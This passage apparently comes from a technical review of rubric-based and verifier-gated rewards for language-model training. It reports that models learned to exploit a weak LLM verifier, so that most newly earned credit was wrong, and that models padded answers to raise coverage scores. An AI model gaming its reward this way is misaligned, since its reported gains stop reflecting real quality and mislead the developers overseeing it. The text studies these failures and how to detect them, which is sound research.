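| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric raised both scores relative to the sum, with appropriateness rising from 29.5 to 45.8 at 8 billion parameters. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the model close to its original behaviour on both measures.

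The table doesn't show that gates are necessary, however. A single grade for the whole checklist did just as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each dimension. The researchers accept this and don't claim that an all-or-nothing rule is better. None of the successful rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

All of them also left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because adding material for another dimension still raised the reward. Even so, changing the aggregation recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. This complicates the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues gave for a similar reversal, which they suspected came from checklists that cover too little of what to avoid. The aggregation and the checklists may both be partly responsible, since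 most of the loss remained after the change.

The effect also varied by subject. On a smaller set of 200 prompts per domain, summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A language model, not clinicians, judged the answers, and neither measure isolates factual accuracy. The result still matters for factuality rewards that measure coverage as a share of key points, such as the three-part sum described earlier. If the minor points are much easier to include than the central one, a model could likewise raise its coverage by including them instead.

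### What a gate does with a verifier's mistakes

A gate gives credit for quality only if the verifier accepts the answer, so a wrong verdict affects that credit too. A wrong verdict changes the reward by h under G · h, which is 0.9 for an answer of quality 0.9, compared with 0.5 for any answer under 0.5G + 0.5h. The most appealing answers therefore lose the most from a false rejection, and well-written false answers gain the most from a false acceptance.

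Li and colleagues' guarantee for TAG assumes that the anchor is never wrong. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts a failed answer with probability a. The easy behaviour then earns the full reward whenever the verifier makes this mistake, since it always meets the auxiliary score. The hard behaviour earns only 1/(1 + λ) when it meets the primary score alone. Comparing the average rewards shows that the hard behaviour still comes out ahead only if

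$$\lambda < \frac{\rho\,(1-a)}{a}$$

With a perfect verifier, any λ satisfies this condition. If ρ is 0.1 and the verifier accepts 5% of failed answers, λ must be below 1.9. If it accepts 20%, λ must be below 0.4. At that rate, the λ = 1 that Li and colleagues used would reward fluent falsehoods more than honest attempts at hard questions. With a smaller style bonus, the gate still works when the verifier accepts more failed answers.

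The verifier's error rate can also rise during training, as the model learns which mistakes raise its reward. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on summed checklists with two verifiers. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. Credit counted as wrong when the majority of three leading models disagreed with it.

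Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of the credit the model had newly learned to earn was wrong according to all three judges. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak verifier in the same way.

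Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted a point that was on topic but wasn't the one required. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

That mistake could be a particular problem for gates like ProRubric's, where the judge gives a single verdict on several requirements. A judge that overlooks one unmet requirement would give credit for the whole dimension. Checking each requirement separately and multiplying the verdicts would avoid this, but a single false rejection would then fail the whole dimension. Mahmoud and colleagues used only a weighted sum, so their experiments can't show which error would do more harm.

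The reward from a weak verifier keeps rising after answers have stopped improving, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that is cheaper than repeatedly scoring answers with three leading models. They had the model being trained write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell without the checklist. This difference closely tracked the three leading models' scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in those scores.

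A stronger verifier reduced the harm to overall quality, as rated by judges without the checklist, but didn't remove it. On a seven-point scale, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one, and the model trained with the strong one still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.
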